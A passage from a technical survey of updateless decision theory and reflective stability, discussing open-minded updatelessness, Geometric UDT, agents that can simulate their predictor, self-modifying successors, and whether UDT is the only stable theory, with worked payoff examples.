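The first such proposal concerns possibilities that an agent hasn't thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) calls an agent closed-minded if she sticks to her plan when a new possibility occurs to her. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had if she had been aware of the possibility from the start, and then follows the best policy according to that prior. She doesn't update on what she has observed, even if an observation brought the possibility to mind.

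Their example is a game of Chicken at the stakes used above. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and chooses his best response to it. If her policy is to keep going whatever he does, he will swerve and she will lose nothing. She adopts this policy, and then sees him keep going. It now occurs to her for the first time that he might be a crazy driver who never swerves. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of one half. By her revised prior, the two policies compare as follows:

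> Keep going: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5
>
> Swerve if he keeps going: −1

An open-minded Alice swerves, as she would for any revised probability above one in ten, while a closed-minded Alice keeps going and crashes if he is crazy.

However, open-mindedness also makes Alice exploitable. A normal driver who foresees that she will change her mind can keep going so that the idea of a crazy driver occurs to her and she swerves. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also describe a version of Alice who revises her policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. A normal driver can't make her swerve this way, but she will crash into a driver who really is crazy. They prefer the exploitable version because its policy is the best one by the prior Alice now thinks she should have had. In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, they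 defend judging her policy by this prior rather than by the judgement of her less aware earlier self.

How Alice should choose her revised prior is an open question. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Critics object that becoming aware of something new can be evidence about the old possibilities.

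Macé and colleagues don't claim that an open-minded agent would remain open-minded. They think she could want to become closed-minded only because of one or more of three things: open-mindedness might take more computation, it might lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse, or other agents might treat her differently because of it, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. Policy fairness would exclude the first reason, along with any special treatment that doesn't depend on what she would do. The worry about her future beliefs would remain. They can't analyse that worry because their framework doesn't model what an agent expects to believe after thinking of possibilities she can't yet conceive of.

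Demski wants an agent's prior to change in response to ordinary evidence too. In 2024, he considered a requirement called Eventual Learning. An agent who satisfies it always follows UDT, but she updates the prior she uses on more and more of her past observations, perhaps after a long delay. In the endless mugging, she would pay Omega for some time and eventually stop. By her original prior, each week she refuses costs her $4,950, so at the start she would pay to prevent herself from ever stopping. Eventual Learning therefore conflicts with reflective consistency in this case. Demski offered it to show that UDT can fail to learn, and didn't insist that every rational agent should satisfy it.

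He also suggested treating the agent's possible branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will call only five times about the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. Instead of averaging her final wealth over the two branches, she multiplies the two amounts:

| Times she pays on heads | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
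| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses, whereas a UDT agent who values every dollar equally would pay all five times. A product is zero when either factor is zero, so this rule never takes everything from one branch to benefit the other.

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski applies the same idea to hypotheses about values. He starts from a fallback, which is the policy an updateful agent would follow. For each hypothesis h, he takes the amount by which a policy improves on the fallback if h is true, and multiplies these gains together. This is John Nash's solution to the problem of dividing the gains from a bargain:

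> policy = argmax over π of the product over h of [E(u | h, π) − E(u | h, fallback)]

In the puppies and rainbows case, the fallback is to match the world. When both worlds count equally, this is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows would raise the first figure to 200 but lower the second to zero, so the rule excludes it. Every other policy that raises one figure also lowers the other, so the machine cannot improve on the fallback under this rule.

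The rule allows trades that are good on both hypotheses. Suppose rainbow-world could yield 180 worth of puppies and puppy-world could yield 200 worth of rainbows. Making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world would be worth 200 on the rainbow hypothesis and 180 on the puppy hypothesis, twice what matching each world's values gives. The machine would make this trade, as a plain UDT machine would.

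Demski argues that people know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. This is true compared with the updateful fallback, but not compared with always making rainbows, which is worth 200 to people who value rainbows, while matching is worth only 100 to them. The better argument for Geometric UDT is that it protects people against the worst case, though it lowers expected utility by 5.

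Demski and his commenters found several defects in the formula. If a policy is worse than the fallback on two hypotheses, the two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude such policies explicitly. A more serious defect arises when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so a policy that does no worse than the fallback on either has zero gain on both. That makes the product zero, and the rule gives the fallback the same score as any improvement on the remaining hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an opposite, no improvement on the fallback is possible, and Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests requiring a good result only for a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include actual human values, but he hasn't worked this out.

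Demski doesn't claim that a Geometric UDT agent would choose to remain one. He points out that the agent acts as a UDT agent would with some other prior, which he calls the fair prior, because no other policy would do better on every hypothesis at once. In the example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of one half. With those odds, matching the world and always making rainbows both have an expected utility of about 94.7. So if the machine evaluates changes to itself by the fair prior, it is reflectively consistent but indifferent to becoming a machine that only makes rainbows. If it uses the even odds it started with, it would give up as much as 5 units of utility to become an ordinary UDT agent. Nobody has claimed that any of these open-minded variants is reflectively stable.

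### When the agent can calculate the prediction

An agent can learn by calculating as well as by observing, and the usual definition of UDT doesn't specify how she should treat what she calculates. The standard illustration is a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which the forum user cousin_it posted in 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*.

In this version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate her, but it understands her decision theory well enough to reason about what she will do. She can simulate the predictor, so before choosing, she can work out its prediction. She is then certain what the opaque box contains, and conditioning on her own choice doesn't change that, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking one. The predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the box empty and she gets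 $1,000. A less powerful agent who couldn't work out the prediction would take one box and get $1,000,000.

This resembles the transparent Newcomb problem, except that the agent calculates what she would otherwise see. UDT handles the transparent version by evaluating the agent's policies without considering what she sees. UDT fails here because a prior in the usual sense already assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, including the output of the predictor's program.

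Not everyone agrees that the agent makes a mistake. A comment under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that in formal versions of the problem, the agent can't prove that the predictor's system of reasoning is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that she will take one box when she won't. One could argue that she is right to take both boxes if she has no assurance that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The commenter still found it worrying that she can prove taking one box would leave her with nothing, yet can't prove it would get her the million.

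Another reply is that if running the simulation settles what the agent will do, the choice that matters is the one she made beforehand, when she faced an ordinary Newcomb problem. Garrabrant's 2016 essay develops a similar idea into a general account of updatelessness about calculation. In this account, a version of the agent limited to a fixed amount of computation chooses a policy before she does the harder calculations, specifying how she will act on each possible result. In cousin_it's problem, she can resolve to take one box whatever the simulation shows.

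Garrabrant then points out that such a policy is a program. Instead of listing a response to each result, the limited agent can write one program that does the harder calculations and returns the response, and run it when she has more computing power. Choosing a program for her more powerful later self to run is what an agent does when she builds a successor. So for agents whose computing power grows over time and who can rewrite themselves, Garrabrant claims that the updateless version of X and son-of-X are the same. This leaves open which rule the limited agent should use to choose the program, though Garrabrant notes that people often take it to be EDT.

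If this is right, an agent gets updatelessness about calculation by making the choice early, and the result is only as good as the rule and beliefs she had then. One commenter reassured people who build such agents that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble whether or not it replaces itself.

Dai had made a similar proposal in 2011 but saw a problem with deciding how much computation to allow. With too little, the limited agent will estimate mathematical probabilities poorly and may choose a terrible policy. With too much, she may calculate facts that she would have done better not to know when choosing, as in the mugging over a digit of pi. She needs enough computation to understand the game but too little to learn the digit, and such an amount may not exist. Dai also expected a harmful race between people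 who build such agents. Each would have a reason to allow less computation than would otherwise be best, so that their agent could commit before it learned what the others had committed to.

Garrabrant accepted that the problem was unsolved. He planned to treat the budget as an adjustable setting and prove that an agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if its budget is high enough. Such a result would show what a good budget could achieve, but not how to find one.

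### What the 2025 proofs leave open

The proofs of UDT's reflective consistency that Demski and colleagues published in 2025 don't cover agents who learn by calculation. Their paper ends with a sketch of how to extend the results using logical induction. In this framework, a reasoner only has to make sure that nobody can exploit her in a way that is easy to describe and compute. She doesn't have to avoid every Dutch book, which would require her to know every mathematical truth.

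The most basic difficulty is that such a reasoner's starting beliefs can be almost anything, because she hasn't had time to make them coherent. Demski and colleagues call this prior terrible. An agent following UDT does what she would have committed to at the start, which is unwise if those commitments would have been arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like her to behave as if she had updated on her calculations whenever that benefits her, much as a UDT agent does with the demonstration tosses in one version of the biased-coin mugging. They don't yet know how to guarantee this.

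It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, because her probabilities may change while her evidence stays the same. One proposal is to treat her entire state of belief as the observation, so that a policy assigns an act to every state of belief she might reach. But if she is a logical inductor, at any moment she assigns probabilities to only a finite list of sentences. A sentence that recorded all of those probabilities would be longer than any sentence on the list, so she would have no probability for it. She therefore couldn't calculate the average over her possible states of belief that UDT requires.

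In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for the probabilities of these longer sentences, which make it possible to treat each change of belief as ordinary Bayesian updating. Demski and colleagues think this solves the problem of size. A UDT agent also needs sensible expectations conditional on her own responses, and here they offer only conjectures. One condition is that what she expects from two sums of money together should equal the total of what she expects from each. Another, which Soto proposed, is that she should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a proof for UDT 1.0. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski produced no theorem, and the paper describes the version of UDT that came out of it as not very good.

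*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the unsigned manuscript that lets an agent improve her estimates over many rounds, claims to remove the need for unlimited calculation. However, its central result assumes the conditions on belief that Demski and colleagues had only conjectured would be enough. It also assumes that the agent's estimates come to match what she receives from each pair of responses. This assumption is reasonable for button presses that she can repeat and check, but she will never receive anything from the lizards or from the other side of Omega's coin.

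## Whether updateless decision theory is the only stable theory

The trouble with bad priors would matter more if every agent who thought hard enough about how she decides ended up adopting UDT. In 2010, Yudkowsky argued that CDT and EDT agents who can modify themselves would choose to imitate his timeless decision theory on a large class of problems. Martín Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if being able to make commitments never improves its followers' results. He is "pretty sure" that only complete updatelessness is stable in this sense, though he also thinks it is a bad idea.

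Yudkowsky later took a less sweeping view. In 2018 he said that decision theory has "multiple fixpoints", meaning theories whose followers would keep them, and that CDT turns into son-of-CDT rather than functional decision theory.

### Gloria and Reena

The 2010 argument relies on an imaginary agent called Gloria. In a decision-determined problem (one that satisfies the fairness assumption), each way of choosing has an expected utility that is the same for everyone who chooses that way. Gloria knows these expected utilities and chooses in the way with the highest. In Newcomb's problem, she compares being someone who takes one box with being someone who takes both, and takes one. No other agent can systematically outperform her on decision-determined problems, so she never wishes for a different theory. Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to choose as she does whenever an agent fully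 understands such a problem.

Reena is a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions. If she knows she will face Newcomb's problem, she resolves to take one box. If she knows only that some problem like it may arise, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in her place. CDT already agrees with Gloria on problems where only past acts matter, so Yudkowsky concludes that Reena makes herself decide exactly as Gloria does.

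That conclusion is too strong. Reena doesn't become Gloria, because she sees no benefit in copying Gloria when the predictor examined Reena before she made her resolution. By her own estimate, she would do better to become P-bot, the successor with a cut-off. The modest claim about a large class of problems still holds.

EDT agents have a different reason to change. In a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, an agent drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other a desire for vanilla. She then picks an ice cream. The experimenters pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda and $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla. The two sodas are equally likely, and 90% of the people who pick either flavour drank the matching soda. An EDT agent estimates her winnings as follows:

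| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing after the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Committing before the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

If she waits, she will eat chocolate, because choosing it is evidence that she drank the lucrative soda. Beforehand, she would pay up to $1,000 to commit herself to eating vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about the soda. Gloria eats vanilla whether she decides beforehand or waits.

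Reflection moves the EDT agent towards Gloria in this case, but it doesn't clearly move her towards UDT, which also evaluates by conditioning. If a UDT agent thought that the soda influenced which policy she settled on, she would see a policy of eating chocolate as good news and adopt it. Her earlier and later decisions would then be evidence about different things. The proofs of UDT's reflective consistency rule this out by assumption.

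### What follows from a fixed prior

A narrower form of the convergence claim has a short proof. Suppose an agent judges every possible successor by a prior P, whatever she has observed since, and conditions on the policy that the successor would carry out:

> V(π) = E(u | my policy is π)

Suppose also that she can install any policy for free, including any way of responding to later offers of self-modification, and that a policy has the same value however she comes to carry it out. Let X be any decision theory and π_X the policy that its followers carry out. By this standard, she has no strict preference for replacing X only if:

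> V(π_X) ≥ V(π) for every policy π

This means that π_X is an ex ante optimal policy, one with the highest expected utility under the prior. UDT 1.1 with prior P selects its policy by the same condition. A follower of X therefore makes the same choices as a UDT 1.1 agent, unless several policies tie for best. She may use a quite different method to make them, such as a lookup table or a lucky rule of thumb, so the proof shows only that the behaviour is unique.

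The premises of this argument already contain most of its conclusion. UDT maximizes V, so an agent who judges successors by V has already accepted UDT's standard. With a different standard, the same steps lead to a different conclusion. For example, in the counterfactual mugging with $10 at stake on heads and $100 on tails, an EDT agent who has seen heads is content only with successors that refuse to pay.

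Soto's claim adds the requirement that the agent never gain from a commitment. Suppose she judges policies by even odds before the toss and by her updated beliefs after it. If she is going to refuse to pay on heads, then before the toss she would spend up to $45 to bind herself to pay. If she is going to pay on heads, then after seeing heads she would spend up to $10 to get out of it. Either way, she would gain from a commitment at some point. If she might face a mugging over anything she could observe, she can avoid this only by never changing the beliefs she uses to evaluate policies.

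This supports Soto's claim for agents who compare policies by expected utility and think such muggings could happen. An agent who is certain that her response to one observation will never affect her prospects after another can update and still have no use for commitments. Soto's requirement also doesn't determine which beliefs the agent should keep, or whether she should evaluate policies by conditioning on them or by their causal effects.

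### Different priors

Suppose two UDT agents disagree about Omega's coin before the toss. One gives heads a probability of 50%, and the other gives it 95%. For the second agent, a policy of paying is worth:

> 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50

She refuses, and she would pay up to $4.50 to avoid becoming like the first agent. The first agent would pay up to $45 to avoid becoming like her. When the coin lands heads, both know it, but they still act differently. Updateful agents who start with different probabilities would agree at this point because neither would give any weight to tails, whereas the two UDT agents still disagree about how much tails should count.

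We could say that UDT agents with different priors follow one theory with different inputs, just as EDT agents with different beliefs all follow EDT even though they act differently. UDT may then still be the only stable theory. But knowing that reflective agents will all follow UDT with some prior doesn't help much in predicting how they will behave.

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee a single outcome either. In Chicken, a driver who gives way loses 1, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will keep going whatever she does, and Bob is sure that Alice will swerve. Both are right. Alice swerves because she would rather lose 1 than 10, and Bob keeps going. Neither has a reason to want a different policy, and the same would be true if their roles were reversed.

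One participant in a discussion with Soto concluded that choosing a decision theory is a strategic act. If Alice adopts a theory that always gives way to a committed opponent, Bob's best reply is to adopt one that never gives way and to make this obvious to her. If she instead adopts a theory under which Bob does best by doing his part in an arrangement she considers fair, his best reply is to do so. Whether a theory is worth adopting therefore depends partly on which theories other agents will adopt.

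### Conditioning or causal effects

UDT in Dai's form evaluates policies by conditioning on them. An agent could hold on to her prior just as firmly and evaluate policies by their causal effects instead. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem that separates the two, in which the predictor works from the agent's genes. At any time after her birth, committing to take one box can no longer cause the predictor to expect it. Assume an infallible predictor and the usual amounts, and let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The two kinds of updateless agent then value the policies as follows:

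| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| By conditioning | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| By causal effects | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

Each agent would turn down the other's program. The agent who conditions would expect to lose $999,000 by switching, and the causal agent $1,000. More reflection won't make them agree, because each compares the two methods using her own. P-bot is a causal agent whose prior is the CDT agent's 7 a.m. beliefs.

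The two methods agree if the causal agent evaluates her policy from an early enough standpoint. Cooper and colleagues point out that one could in principle start before her birth and imagine her intervening on her own genes. From that standpoint, every connection between her policy and the prediction is causal. But an agent who is already alive sees no gain in adopting it, because it would lead her to leave $1,000 behind.

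The followers of conditioning get richer here, and people often recommend it on those grounds, but its followers can also do worse. Suppose a manufacturer builds equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoking is worth 10 to one kind and −1 to the other, and being destroyed is worth −100 to both. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and will destroy them whether or not they smoke. The robots choose according to their preferences but can't observe those preferences, so a robot can learn which kind it is only from what it does.

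For a smoke-loving EDT robot, smoking is evidence that it is on the list. It is willing to smoke only if smoking raises its probability of being on the list by no more than 10 percentage points. If each robot smokes by accident 1% of the time, the smoke-lovers will settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time, since at that rate smoking and abstaining look equally good to them, and the hunter still destroys them. Smoke-loving CDT robots always smoke, and each is better off by nearly 10 than a smoke-loving EDT robot.

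Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the EDT robots. Installing a rule to smoke would reveal a robot's preferences as clearly as smoking would. The robot could instead install a rule to smoke only if its hidden preferences favour smoking. But a robot that dislikes smoking would reject this rule, because as far as it knows, its successor might turn out to be a smoker. Installing the rule would therefore also be evidence of being on the list. The EDT robots keep using EDT, although CDT robots in the same position do better.

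With other payoffs, EDT does better than CDT. Suppose a kingdom has equal numbers of good and evil people, and nobody knows which kind she is. A good person values taking a magic sword at 10 if she is good and at −90 if she is evil, because the sword torments evil people. An evil person values taking it at 0 if she is good and at −100 if she is evil, so she never has a reason to take it. A good person who follows CDT and thinks she is equally likely to be good or evil values taking the sword at −40, so she leaves it alone. A good person who follows EDT reasons that only a good person would take it, so she takes it and gets 10. Some people think CDT is right here, because by the agent's initial odds, taking the sword carried an even chance of lifelong torment.

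Both examples require agents who can't observe their own preferences. If a robot could observe its own preference for smoking, it would learn nothing more about itself by lighting a cigarette. It would then make the same choice under CDT and EDT.

### An exploited agent that stays as it is

Yudkowsky argued in the 2018 discussion that CDT's successor would not change even if it did badly against other agents. He used a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A player who follows a logical decision theory might refuse any offer below $9.99. If a CDT agent foresees this, she offers $9.99 and keeps one cent. She could build a successor to bargain for her, but she expects the other player to make the same demand of anything she builds. She believes nothing she does now can change that demand, so she builds a successor that accepts the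 cent.

Others in the discussion doubted that anyone could exploit the successor so easily. To single it out, the other player has to know that a CDT agent built it, and the successor might be able to hide its origin. It is also unclear which agents would count as a CDT agent's successors, since any CDT agent's acts affect which agents exist later. But if Yudkowsky is right about the exploitation, the case for multiple fixed points is stronger, because the successor would see no reason to change even while losing nearly everything to its rivals.

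Competition might eliminate such agents even if reflection wouldn't. But Soto doubts that completely updateless agents would last long in practice either, because the world is too complex for their priors to cover. Survival is a different test from reflective stability, and the two may favour different theories.

### Rules that never change themselves

Some rules survive reflection only because they ignore results. Yudkowsky jokes in a footnote about an agent who always chooses the alphabetically first option. Asked to choose a decision theory, she keeps her own, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal", "evidential" and "updateless", but she would switch to a theory called "abacus" if offered one. An agent who refuses all changes to her program but otherwise follows CDT is more stable.

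The short proof applies only to agents who judge successors by expected utility, so these agents are not counterexamples to it. They can also do very badly as measured by V. For example, the agent who refuses all changes will turn down the patch that would make her one-box in Newcomb's problem, even if it is offered before the predictor examines her. If she prefers the patch but her program prevents her from acting on that preference, she is reflectively inconsistent, even though she never changes. If her program gives her no preference about the patch, she counts as reflectively consistent.

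Excluding such rules requires the extra premise that an agent should judge her own theory by its results. Most people would accept this premise for a theory of rational choice, but an agent who doesn't already care about results need not accept it on reflection.

### Causal decision theory with beliefs about being simulated

CDT can recommend one-boxing to an agent who thinks she may be inside the predictor's simulation. If suitable beliefs always made CDT recommend the same actions as UDT, a CDT agent who held them would have no reason to replace her theory. Cooper and colleagues investigate how far this approach extends.

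They mostly use the self-indication assumption, the rule by which Sleeping Beauty gives tails two thirds, and call it generalised thirding. Take a predictor who is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. There is always one real agent and on average half a simulated one, so the agent gives a probability of one third to being simulated. If she cares about the real player's winnings, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by:

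> ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

This comparison is the same whatever she expects her other self to do. In this problem, CDT therefore selects the ex ante optimal policy.

In other problems it only permits that policy. Cooper and colleagues use a form of CDT that approves a policy if it is ratifiable, meaning that departing from it on one occasion, while following it on all the others, would not have better effects. Building on a 1997 result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, they show that a policy is ratifiable exactly when expected utility, calculated from the prior, has no upward slope as the agent starts to shift towards any act. The best policy always meets this condition, but so does a policy that is only better than its neighbours, or one at a local minimum where the slope is zero.

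Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora wakes and chooses twice, without remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. She can choose at random, cooperating with probability p. Each time Theodora wakes, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Her probability of cooperating on one awakening is F(p), and Dorothea's expected utility follows from it:

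> F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³
>
> Expected utility = 2 × (1 − p) + 3 × F(p)²

CDT with thirding permits three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility by the prior | Rank among all policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Better than its neighbours |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Worst |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Best |

Always defecting passes because Dorothea has no reason to cooperate if she expects her other selves to defect. There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. If she is simulated, cooperating achieves nothing because the other two simulations in her group of three will outvote her, and if she is real, it costs her 2. When p is about 0.36, her chance of swaying a majority is just large enough to balance the cost of cooperating. She is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so she has no reason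 to abandon this policy, even though it is the worst one available.

A CDT agent who expects to always defect would give up as much as 0.11 units of utility to install the policy that cooperates 88% of the time, if she could install it before Theodora runs any simulations. She is therefore reflectively inconsistent, even though her twin's reasoning and her beliefs about being simulated are the same as for an agent who already follows the best policy.

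Jessica Taylor published a related result in 2016. According to the title of her post, every UDT policy in "memoryless Cartesian environments" is also a policy of CDT with the self-indication assumption. Dorothea's problem is a counterexample to the converse.

Adjusting the agent's beliefs can't always make CDT permit the best policy either. Most of the positive results require that small changes in the agent's policy never cause sudden jumps in how others respond. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without this condition, there is a problem in which CDT rejects the only ex ante optimal policy for any reasonable way of assigning these beliefs. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, thinks that her act makes the copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no probability to being in a situation that can't occur.

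### Other ways to judge a change

The short proof uses one fixed set of beliefs and values to judge every later stage of the agent. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, argues that when an agent foresees changes in her beliefs or preferences, choosing the best strategy in advance is not an adequate general response. On his account, a strategy in the most general sense depends on how the agent's own decision situation changes, instead of on external events. He also rejects sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what her later self will do and plans around it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

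In Spohn's view, the agent also needs a second-order assessment of how favourable each possible change would be. His rule of reflective choice specifies how this assessment should affect her decision. For example, one person might expect to lose her taste for gambling by learning about probability, and another through a head injury. Both foresee the same change in their behaviour, but the first may want to defer to her later self while the second may not.

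A UDT agent can take into account what her later self will have learned, but she still judges that self's new values by her original ones. Reflective choice is a challenge to this premise of the uniqueness argument, not just another policy that might pass the same test. It may also allow more variety among reflective agents, since two agents could disagree about which changes are favourable.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) judges decision theories from the standpoint of an outside policy-maker rather than the agent. The policy-maker can impose one theory on a whole population, and Sjölander ranks theories by the average utility that would result. He also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act that maximizes her own expected utility. As he defines CDT and EDT, agents who follow them instead maximize an average for the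 population they belong to.

Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, and give a good result a value of 1 and a bad one 0. If everyone follows CDT in this sense and has correct beliefs about the population, they all smoke and average 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory each do what suits them and average 1. Sjölander proves that no theory ranks higher than his if agents have correct models of whatever they maximize under their theory, and if a theory affects utility only through the acts it produces. The first assumption is very demanding for personal decision theory, because each agent has to know exactly how much utility every act would bring her. Under CDT as most philosophers use it, an agent can also use what she knows about herself, so the gap between the two theories may be smaller than in the example.

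The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. With the usual amounts, CDT ranks above EDT only if:

> Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

This matches the earlier result that a one-boxing patch earns more only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Personal decision theory also takes both boxes and ties with CDT. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they always dictate the same choice, so any theory that always takes one box ties with EDT. UDT would therefore rank above personal decision theory whenever Δ is greater than 0.001.

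An agent might not keep a highly ranked theory if she were free to change it. A follower of personal decision theory, like a CDT agent, will switch to a one-boxing theory if she knows that adopting it would cause the predictor to fill the box.
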